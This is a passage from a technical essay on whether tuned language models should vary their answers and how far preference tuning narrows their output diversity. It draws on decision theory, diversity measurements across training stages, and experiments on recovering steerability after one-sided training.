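A typical penalty therefore narrows the answers about as much as a developer who values benefit almost linearly would want. Developers did not choose the penalty for this reason, and the share of labellers who prefer A may be very different from the chance that A is right. Still, the comparison makes it harder to call the narrowing a simple mistake.

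The logarithm makes a total benefit of zero infinitely bad, which suits a lineage because extinction is final. It's hard to see why a developer should value users' benefit that way, since helping the thousandth user matters as much as helping the first. A square root is more plausible if some harm arises only when everyone makes the same error at once, but the theory doesn't determine how steeply the value of additional benefit should diminish.

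Some economists arrive at mixed policies by penalising regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what it could have achieved with full knowledge. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022) study a planner who must choose between a treatment and the status quo after seeing experimental results. If 100 patients improved and 99 got worse, the usual rule would be to treat everyone, but if one of the improved patients had got worse instead, it would be to treat nobody. Minimising average squared regret means treating 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

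In the running example, squared regret averages $0.7(1-x)^2+0.3x^2$, which is lowest at 70%. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that matching is optimal whenever there are two equal and opposite possibilities, as there are here. Matching raises the average regret from 0.30 to 0.42 but lowers the average squared regret from 0.30 to 0.21, so it is an improvement only if squaring is the right way to count regret.

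A developer may also distrust the 70% figure. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares ways to choose when a planner knows only the range of each option's possible benefit. Suppose A would satisfy between 40% and 80% of users, and B between 30% and 100%. Regret is the shortfall from the better option, and it could reach 60 percentage points if the model always gives A, or 50 if it always gives B. Splitting the answers, which Manski describes as avoiding "putting all eggs in one basket", limits the regret to 27 points when 45% of users get A and 55% get B.

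But not every cautious rule leads to a mixture. A planner who instead maximises the worst possible outcome would give everyone A, which satisfies at least 40%. Minimising the largest regret, however, always means randomising between two options if either could be the better one, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains. In the running example, a developer who gave the 70% figure no weight would choose a 50/50 split, which cuts the largest possible regret from 1 to 0.5 but ignores whatever evidence favoured A.

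A single cautious answer can also be better than the best mixture. Under the square-root rule, the 84/16 mixture is worth as much as a guaranteed 58% of the full benefit, so an answer that gave users 60% whichever view was right would be better. Under the logarithmic rule, 55% would be enough. For a disputed moral question, an answer that explains both positions and what each depends on may well provide that much benefit.

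### When users can try again

Users who get an unhelpful answer often ask again. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) uses this kind of case to explain when random choice could be optimal. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a model earns extra reward for choosing more randomly. This often works well in practice, although a fixed policy can always achieve the highest expected reward when the reward is known. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that the method makes sense when the reward is uncertain.

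They give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Someone who always looks in the left jar will never find it if it is in the right one. More generally, if a policy gives the right answer with probability $\pi$ on each independent try, success takes $1/\pi$ tries on average. For the 70/30 users, the expected number is

$$\frac{0.7}{x}+\frac{0.3}{1-x}$$

Always giving A leaves the B-users trying forever, so the expected number of tries is infinite. Matching takes 2 tries on average, as does a 50/50 split. The best random policy makes each answer's probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here $\sqrt{0.7}$ to $\sqrt{0.3}$ is about 60 to 40, and the average is 1.92 tries. B gets more than its 30% share because rare answers cause the longest waits. Eysenbach and Levine show that maximum-entropy training produces this policy if the reward for each answer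 is half the logarithm of its probability of being the right one.

However, offering A and then B satisfies 70% of users on the first try and the rest on the second, for an average of 1.3 tries. Random choice wastes tries by repeating answers that have already failed. In another of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, a doctor prescribes a second medicine if the first does not work, and a sensible doctor would remember the first one to avoid prescribing it again.

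Within a conversation, a chatbot can take its earlier answers into account, so randomness helps mainly when a user starts a new chat or software generates many responses separately. Even then, deliberately making the responses differ is better than relying on chance.

The model could also ask which answer the user wants. Suppose one question counts as $c$ failed tries. Asking first and then answering correctly takes the equivalent of $1+c$ tries, which beats the best random policy if $c$ is below 0.92 and beats offering A and then B if $c$ is below 0.3. If one user in ten gives a misleading reply and then needs a second try, asking beats offering A and then B only if $c$ is below 0.2.

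If there are only two options, the model should ask when the question would burden users less overall than the failed tries it would spare the minority. With a 95/5 split, it should usually just answer, because 95% of users would gain nothing from the question. More options strengthen the case for asking. If ten answers are equally likely to be right, picking one at random each time takes 10 tries on average, while going through them without repeats takes 5.5. Asking helps much less if users can't say what they want until they see it. In that case, it is better to offer several short options in one reply, so the user can choose without repeated attempts.

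### The worst-case argument for randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random is much harder to exploit than one who always chooses rock. Eysenbach and Levine extend this idea to models whose rewards are uncertain.

If an adversary in the 70/30 example decides which answer is right after learning the model's probabilities, a model that always gives A satisfies nobody, because the adversary makes B right. If the model gives A with probability $x$, the adversary can limit satisfaction to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. A 50/50 split is therefore the best defence and guarantees 50% satisfaction.

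Randomising helps only if the adversary knows the probabilities but has to move before the answer is drawn. If the adversary could see the answer first, it could always make the other one right, and randomising would achieve nothing. If no adversary is responding to the model's policy, the 70% figure still holds and always giving A is best on average.

The general theorem uses a more unusual adversary, which can add a bonus to the reward for each answer but must add less to some than to others. It does the most damage by adding the least to the answers that the model gives most often. Maximum-entropy training maximises the reward in this worst case. If the original rewards for two options are 2 and 1, the trained model chooses the better option 73% of the time.

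Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give an example of how randomness helps. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always used one route and nearly always hit the barrier, while the random policy often went around it. But their theorem protects only against changes that do not lower the rewards too far, and the protection is substantial only when the entropy bonus is large. The theorem also assumes an adversary that sees the policy before choosing the change.

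Most chatbot users are nothing like this adversary. A bereaved person doesn't become religious because the model usually gives a secular condolence. Some users look for predictable weaknesses, but they can often try repeatedly, and then randomness helps them. Consistently refusing a dangerous request is safer, because if a model refuses only 90% of the time, the retry formula gives someone who asks ten times in separate conversations a 65% chance of getting an answer.

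### Fairness between users

A developer could accept all of these results and still object that always giving A fails the same 30% of users. That objection is about fairness, whereas bet-hedging and the worst-case argument are about robustness to being wrong. The mathematics can be the same for both, so they are easy to confuse.

*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers a planner who dislikes large differences in regret between people. This planner will often split treatments even when the evidence about each group is clear, because the groups need different things and the planner cannot fully distinguish them. In the running example, A-users get the wrong answer with probability $1-x$ and B-users with probability $x$. The average of the squares is $0.7(1-x)^2+0.3x^2$, the same expression that led to matching before. The 70% is now the share of people who want A, which the developer may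 know with certainty, rather than the chance that A is right for everyone.

Fairness does not clearly favour matching, though. Under matching, A-users get their answer 70% of the time and B-users only 30%. Giving both groups an equal chance requires a 50/50 split, which satisfies even fewer people. Some people would also object to giving different answers to users who send the same message. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" can require one treatment for everyone. When two options carry equal stakes, this requirement doubles the largest possible regret.

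Lotteries are a reasonable way to share something scarce, such as a single donated kidney. Answers are not scarce, and giving B to a B-user takes nothing from the A-users. The only obstacle is that the model does not know which answer each user wants. If it asks, or mentions both answers, it can satisfy all 100 users, while every lottery leaves some of them with an answer they did not want. Fairness is therefore a strong reason not to ignore the minority, but a weak reason to randomise if the model has any better way to serve them.

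### Testing the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions for bet-hedging to the two versions of the 70/30 example.

| Condition | Users want different things | One answer is right for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gains compound or have diminishing value | Rarely, since satisfied users simply add up | Possibly, if a universal error is worse than many separate ones |
| Luck is shared | No | Yes |
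| No usable cue arrives in time | Often false, since the model can infer or ask | Mostly true for the user's message, but developers can learn more and revise the model |
| No cautious option does nearly as well | Depends on whether one reply can serve both groups | Depends on whether one reply can present the uncertainty honestly |

Whether the theory favors varied answers depends on whether the uncertainty is shared. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, which is deadly when it is sunny. If 75% of seasons are sunny, the fastest-growing lineage puts 75% of its nests in the valley. But *To maximize or randomize?* notes that this explains matching only when the uncertainty affects all individuals in the same way. A language model's uncertainty about which user is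 writing is more like separate weather over each nest.

Users could come to share the same luck if their tastes changed together, for instance after a disaster or a change in the law. A model that kept giving everyone the old majority's answer would then fail most of them. This is closer to the risk an organism faces, but the developer can notice the change and update the model, and news in the prompt may be enough for the model to adjust by itself. Hedging would help only until one of these happened.

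Chatbots can also get cues more easily than seeds can. A seed cannot find out how much rain will fall next month, but a user can usually tell a chatbot what would help. No user, however, can settle uncertainty about what is right for everyone. Hedging across responses is most defensible in that case, though an honest account of the disagreement may still be better.

But some answers cannot be combined. A model can either help with a request or refuse it, and a wedding speech that tries to be both solemn and comic may fail at both. If the model also cannot ask the user which answer they want, it has to choose one. When users differ independently of one another, the best choice is the one that works for most of them.

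Another case for variety doesn't depend on uncertainty. Manski's analysis assumes that giving one person a treatment does not affect anyone else's result, but if hundreds of job applicants receive the same opening sentence, it becomes less useful to each of them. Suppose answer A is worth 0.7 to a user who is the only one to get it, and answer B is worth 0.3. Suppose also that each answer loses value in proportion to the share of users who get it, up to half its value when everyone does. The total value to users is then highest when 70% get A and 30% get B. This effect, which biologists would recognise as competition, can justify varying the answers even when everyone wants the same thing.

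### Responses do not reproduce

Evolution favours bet-hedging because each generation produces the next, so a bad generation reduces all the later ones. Giving one user an unhelpful condolence doesn't limit what a chatbot can say to the next. Users may leave after bad answers, but usually one at a time and for separate reasons. The main reason to care about the geometric mean therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot.

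It returns in part when developers train new models on the outputs of old ones. Suppose they keep only the answers users liked. If the first model gives A and B equally often to the 70/30 users, the odds of A in the training data rise by a factor of 7/3 each round, and after five rounds A makes up 98.6% of the data. If tastes then shifted to B and the model had stopped producing it, developers could not recover B by filtering the model's answers. A reserve of minority answers would then be useful, like a seed bank, because developers could use it to reintroduce B.

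A model's answers can become less varied even when nothing favours one answer over another. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that trains repeatedly on samples of its own responses. On average, each update leaves the probabilities about the same, but random sampling error lowers the expected entropy under fairly general conditions. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency when they penalised every response instead of rewarding it.

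Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift. Suppose a model starts with a 70/30 mixture of answers A and B, and each new version exactly copies the proportions in 100 answers from the previous one. The chance that two of the model's answers differ starts at 42% and falls by about 1% of its value each round, reaching 15% after 100 rounds. Eventually only one answer remains, and there is a 30% chance that it is B.

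Developers therefore have a reason to keep varied responses in their training data and to show labellers answers that the current model rarely gives. They can do both without giving random answers to users of the finished model. Even when outputs reproduce, evolutionary theory predicts only which answers will persist, and those may not be good for users. In Cooper's example, the dark rabbits help their lineage because some of them lose, so a trait can persist without being good for every individual that has it.

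## Measurements of how far tuned models narrow

The tuning formulas describe an optimum that real models may not reach, so researchers measure how far models narrow by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the responses. They usually find that tuned models vary less than untuned ones, but how much less depends a lot on what they count as a difference.

### Four measures of variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four measures of diversity, which can give very different results for the same set of responses.

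The simplest measure is the number of distinct phrases, from one to five tokens long, which shows how varied the wording is. Karouzos and colleagues divide this count by the number expected in random text of the same length, so that long responses do not score higher just for being long.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much a model's responses differ in meaning. A separate neural network turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Embedding distance is one minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses.

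The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of responses, the score is

$$VS = e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i}$$

The Vendi score of 16 responses ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 16, if they are completely unrelated. A model that sends eight secular condolences and eight religious ones, with one fixed wording for each kind, would score 2 if the two wordings had nothing in common. But they share a topic, a length and a tone, so their similarity might be 0.7, which gives a Vendi score of only 1.5 and an average embedding distance of 0.16. A model can therefore score well below 2 even if it gives two quite different answers equally often.

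For the last measure, a classifier estimates the probability that one response implies another and the probability that the two contradict each other. The score is one minus the average of the first probability minus the second. It is 0 if all the responses imply one another, about 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction is more common than implication.

### Losses at each stage of training

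Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and the versions, or checkpoints, saved after each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. The 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, included summaries, code, maths, stories and contested topics. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times.

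All the checkpoints come from one base model, which had learned only to predict text. The developers trained it further along three lines. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

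The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both lines. Because it is not preference tuning, the argument that preference tuning amplifies majorities applies here only to the DPO stage. DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct line, but little remained for it to remove in the Think line.

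Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their data. The Think models imitated about 2.3 million responses from only two other models, while the Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning. Training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that this model had lost.

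The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording did not narrow in the same way. For the Think model's stories, the distinct-phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone who counted only phrases would conclude that tuning had made the stories more varied.

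### Value-laden prompts

Answers became much less varied on PRISM, one of two prompt sets that Karouzos and colleagues used to test whether tuning imposes a single perspective on contested topics. Embedding distance fell by 78% in both lines, from 0.41 to 0.09, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

Karouzos and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the Think line narrowed most on value-laden tasks. They count two sets as value-laden, TruthfulQA and WildBench. The Think model lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, but those questions test common misconceptions and so have right answers. It lost only 48% on WildBench, compared with 80% on one set of news summaries, where values hardly matter.

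The contradiction score on PRISM barely changed, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. The responses became much more alike in their embeddings but did not come to imply one another, so a 78% fall in embedding distance does not mean that 78% of the viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the Think model's responses still expressed different positions or were just inconsistent.

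They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to check whether reasoning was narrowing the answers. They report that variety did not recover, and conclude that the loss comes from training. Summaries are an exception in their data. For one set of news articles, embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22 without reasoning. However, the rate at which an AI judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

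### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

There are many ways to be wrong, so a model that makes fewer mistakes usually varies less. Suppose a model answers a sum 16 times, gets it right eight times and gives eight different wrong answers. If training removes the mistakes, the model will give the same answer every time, and its users will lose nothing. A loss of variety can therefore count against tuning only when it is a loss among good answers.

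Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance over all 16 responses to a prompt, then over only the correct ones.

| Task | All responses: base | All responses: Think | Correct only: base | Correct only: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.064 |
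| GSM8K (maths) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.333 | 0.187 |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among incorrect programs. The base model's programs differed greatly from one another, but its few correct programs were almost as similar as the Think model's. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its format, almost all the loss was among correct responses.

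Karouzos and colleagues report that under 10% of the loss occurred among correct answers for HumanEval, 38% for MBPP, 57–64% for maths and 83% for IFEval. The averages in the table imply higher shares for every task except HumanEval (65% for MBPP, for example), but they rank the tasks in the same order. The comparison is also imperfect because it includes only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model was right in 18% of its attempts at HumanEval, so its correct programs probably came mostly from the easier problems.

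Even a real loss of variety among correct answers may not matter to someone who needs only one solution, but it matters more when software can generate many attempts and compare them. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's only from 93% to 93.4%. The base model's variety made extra attempts useful, but a single answer from the Think model was still more accurate than the base model's most common answer out of 16.

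The tuned models' results on HumanEval are less one-sided. With a single attempt, the Think model solved 88% of the problems and the Instruct model 81%. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98% and the Think model 96%.

Nobody can split the loss on PRISM this way, because contested questions have no answer key. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' responses to the base model's more than 90% of the time, which is good evidence that the typical response improved. But the judge compared one response with another, so its verdicts do not show whether the 16 responses together covered fewer views after tuning.

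### The number of plausible next tokens

Embedding distance compares finished responses. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measured how many options a model has at each step as it writes. If $H$ is the output entropy in bits and $N$ is the length of the response in tokens, the branching factor is

$$B = 2^{H/N}$$

A branching factor of 3 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

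Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using 50 responses to each prompt. The aligned versions had branching factors two to five times lower. The gap was often widest at the start of a response, where the factor could be 12 for a base version and 1.2 for an aligned one.

Small differences in the branching factor compound over a response. A 50-token response has about $7 \times 10^{23}$ equally likely versions at a branching factor of 3, and about 9,100 at 1.2. The branching factor does not separate differences in wording from differences in substance, so those 9,100 versions could all give the same answer or include several different ones.

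The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, even in base models, because the tokens already written limit what can sensibly follow. The opening therefore has a large influence on the rest. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, such as "Sure", the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that alignment mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. If so, a different opening or prompt might still lead to the other paths.

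### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that models from different companies have become strikingly alike. If so, a user who dislikes one chatbot's answer may gain little by trying another. They collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, reporting detailed results for 25. Each model answered each prompt 50 times.

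In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 responses from 25 models and saw two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They warn that repeated exposure to such uniform output could make human thought more uniform.

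They also collected 25 human judgements for each of several hundred responses and pairs of responses. Reward models and AI judges agreed with people less when people considered the responses about equally good. If a reward model gives unequal scores to equally good answers, tuning will needlessly narrow the model's answers. But correlations usually fall when the things being compared differ little, which weakens this result as evidence of a flaw in reward models.

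### A fairer baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these claims, partly using the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues shared. Their main objection is that a similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with.

Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as their baseline. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

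Much, but not all, of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured arises because the responses answer the same question. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the claim about metaphors. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these responses, compared with 90.2% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the new responses and 3.3% of the old ones.

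The reanalysis therefore supports the finding that the models' answers are concentrated, but not that they form two clusters. The models have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is arguably more uniform than two clusters would be. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Many of the rare metaphors came from responses that offered several at once. Five of the 15 models produced all 132 of these responses, and one of them answered this way 86% of the time. The effective number of metaphors (the exponential of the entropy of their shares) was 6.2 when every metaphor in every response was counted, but only 1.9 among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% of which used the river. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from hedging within a response, and a user of one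 of the other ten models would rarely have seen it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if each model's responses were unlike any other model's, and about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote a response. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody knows what number to expect from 25 models that do differ.

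The two groups also disagree about remedies. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote calls for training-level solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as premature because changing the prompt also helps. The most effective changes, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling images, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. However, the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test the quality of the new metaphors. A revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* treats training as one part of a broader solution and adds that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

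Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models are reproducing a human habit if 85% of people asked for a metaphor for time would choose a river, but are far narrower than people if only 20% would. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from paid volunteers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results.

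### Variation within and between people

Some older studies of people provide a baseline for other questions. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) uses one in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. A person's two choices tended to be closer to each other than to other people's choices. People's choices vary partly because individuals are inconsistent, but mostly because people have different associations.

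Murthy and colleagues measured how much individuals differ by comparing the average distance between one person's two colours with the average distance between different people's colours. A larger gap means that individuals differ more. A model that picked colours at random would produce a lot of variety but almost no gap, because one simulated person's two colours would be about as far apart as two different people's. The human score was 15.8.

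One study compared five pairs of models, each with one preference-tuned model and one without preference tuning. In four of the pairs, the second model had already been trained to follow instructions, so these comparisons isolate the effect of preference tuning better than comparisons with a base model would. To simulate 150 people, the researchers raised the temperature or began the prompt with a description of a person's age, race, home town and job.

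The team's summary, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), reports that no model came close to the human score for colours. The preference-tuned models scored about the same as their counterparts without preference tuning, or lower, except for the Gemma pair when the temperature changed. In a second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The team used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each thing. For people, this probability was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of them were preference-tuned.

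Putting irrelevant or scrambled sentences before the question increased variety more than describing a person did, which suggests that much of the models' variety had little to do with whom they were simulating. All ten models had only seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at simulating a person. But the models without preference tuning scored low, so removing preference tuning would not have produced human-like variety.

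### Models that vary too much

With a human baseline, a model can also turn out to be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ among people and $q_i$ in the model, their collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

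A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people are. In the bereavement example, two randomly chosen users want the same condolence 58% of the time. A model that sends the secular condolence 98% of the time has a ratio of 1.66. A model that randomly sends each condolence half the time has a ratio of 0.86, so it is too varied.

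Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. For programming problems, where exact matches are rare, they measured how similar the programs were in structure instead. Both Gemma models varied less than human programmers, and both Qwen models varied more. The same model can therefore be too narrow for one task and too varied for another.

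Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. In the surveys, all four models were within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples, though small amounts of training first made one model much narrower. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

$$\left|\sum_i q_i^2-\sum_i p_i^2\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model that imitates people accurately enough must therefore match their variety. If the divergence is 0.01, the chance that two of the model's answers are identical differs from the chance for two people's answers by at most 10 percentage points.

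This fits well with the results from Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning on the output of two models removed most of the base model's variety, while fine-tuning on the answers of many people brought variety close to the human level. In both cases, the model's answers became roughly as varied as its fine-tuning examples.

The collision ratio compares only the amount of variety, so a model that sent the religious condolence 70% of the time and the secular one 30% would have a ratio of 1 even though its proportions were backwards. A ratio of 1 is also not necessarily best for users. The model that always sends the secular condolence has a ratio of 1.72, yet it satisfies more of the bereaved users than the matched 70/30 mixture does.

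High similarity between answers is not in itself harmful. If a model always gave the same condolence, with the hedging inside it, its responses would have an embedding distance of zero, a Vendi score of 1 and the highest possible collision ratio, however well they served users. To find out whether narrowing is harmful, researchers have to test whether a tuned model can still give the missing answers when a user needs them.

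## Experiments on what the narrowing costs

A model that suggests recipes with meat by default can still serve a vegan well if it switches to vegan recipes once the user mentions being vegan. A narrow default therefore does users little harm as long as they can easily get the other answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether those answers remain available. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement and checked during training whether the models would still take the other side when told to.

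### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions on which cultures differ, including individualism versus collectivism, acceptance of hierarchy, and tolerance of uncertainty. The researchers trained 12 copies of a model, one towards each side of each dimension. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

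They tested each copy in three ways. In the default test, they asked the question without mentioning any perspective. In the steering test, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, they gave the same principle and asked only which of the two answers fit it. A question counted as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model got it right for both sides.

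The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning on one side's answers, and then after further training on recognition questions.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the trained side's answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
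| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training almost eliminated steerability. The share of steerable questions fell to 27% within the first 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The results were nearly the same for work and family, which the training questions didn't cover, so the models had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

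The researchers also used preference tuning, in the form of RLHF with a very weak KL penalty. The models then gave the trained side's answer by default on 92% of questions when the simulated raters were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of the ratings favoured the other side, and 70% when the ratings split 55/45. The tuning formula predicts this amplification of majorities.

The results for DPO are more encouraging. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty tested, but steerability fell below 25% with a penalty of 0.05 and stayed above 80% with a penalty of 2. A model can therefore have a nearly fixed default and still take the other side on request.

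### How much of the loss a user would see

People rarely ask chatbots to choose between A and B. When Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models write freely, the loss was much smaller. An AI judge rated each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and 7 meant fully on the requested side. Llama-3.1 averaged 6.28 before training. After one-sided training, it averaged 5.12 when told to take the side that training had opposed.

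Near the end of training, the models passed the multiple-choice steering test on only 0.7% of questions. But when told to favour the opposing side, they still leaned that way in their free replies to the same questions, with an average of 4.89. A user who asked such a model to respect hierarchy would probably get weak advice to that effect. This is a real loss, but a much smaller one than the multiple-choice results suggest.

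The free replies also only partly support the claim that stronger preference tuning causes a greater loss of steerability. In the RLHF experiments, steerability fell as training went on, but it did not fall further when the penalty was weaker. The copies with a penalty of 0.1 finished at 4.31, while those with a penalty of 0.001 finished at 5.38. The multiple-choice results for RLHF are less reliable than those for supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned models often gave most of their probability to something other than the letters A and B.

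A model could fail to take a side because it can no longer recognise which answer fits, or because it can but gives the trained answer anyway. On the multiple-choice questions, most steering failures came with a failure of recognition, so Dierking and colleagues favour the first explanation. But their test cannot fully separate the two. Random guessing would pass the recognition test on about a quarter of the questions, and the trained models passed on 11%, so they must often have given the trained side's answer even when the prompt asked which answer fitted the opposite principle. That could be a trained habit of choosing certain answers, and the free replies suggest that the models still understood the other side fairly well.

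Results on a second dataset weaken the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained models on political survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

### Repairing steerability without changing the default

Next, Dierking and colleagues took the 12 one-sided copies of Llama-3.1 and trained them on recognition questions covering both sides. Although this training never told a model to adopt a perspective, steerability returned to 95%, slightly above its original level, and reached at least 77% in every copy. In ten of the 12 copies, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. In one copy, that share fell to 35%.

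The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from transfer between two nearly identical tasks. But free replies improved too. Their average steerability, over both sides, rose from 6.28 before any training to 6.63. This average leaves out malformed replies, which made up 13% of the total and most of one copy's output. On the political questions, steerability rose from 31% to 66% while the default stayed at 90%.

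The repair took few training steps, which suggests that one-sided training had mostly suppressed the models' ability to take the other side rather than erased it. The repair also gives developers a way to preserve that ability without varying the default answer. For example, a model could always send a secular condolence when it knows nothing about the user, and a religious one when the user mentions a funeral Mass.

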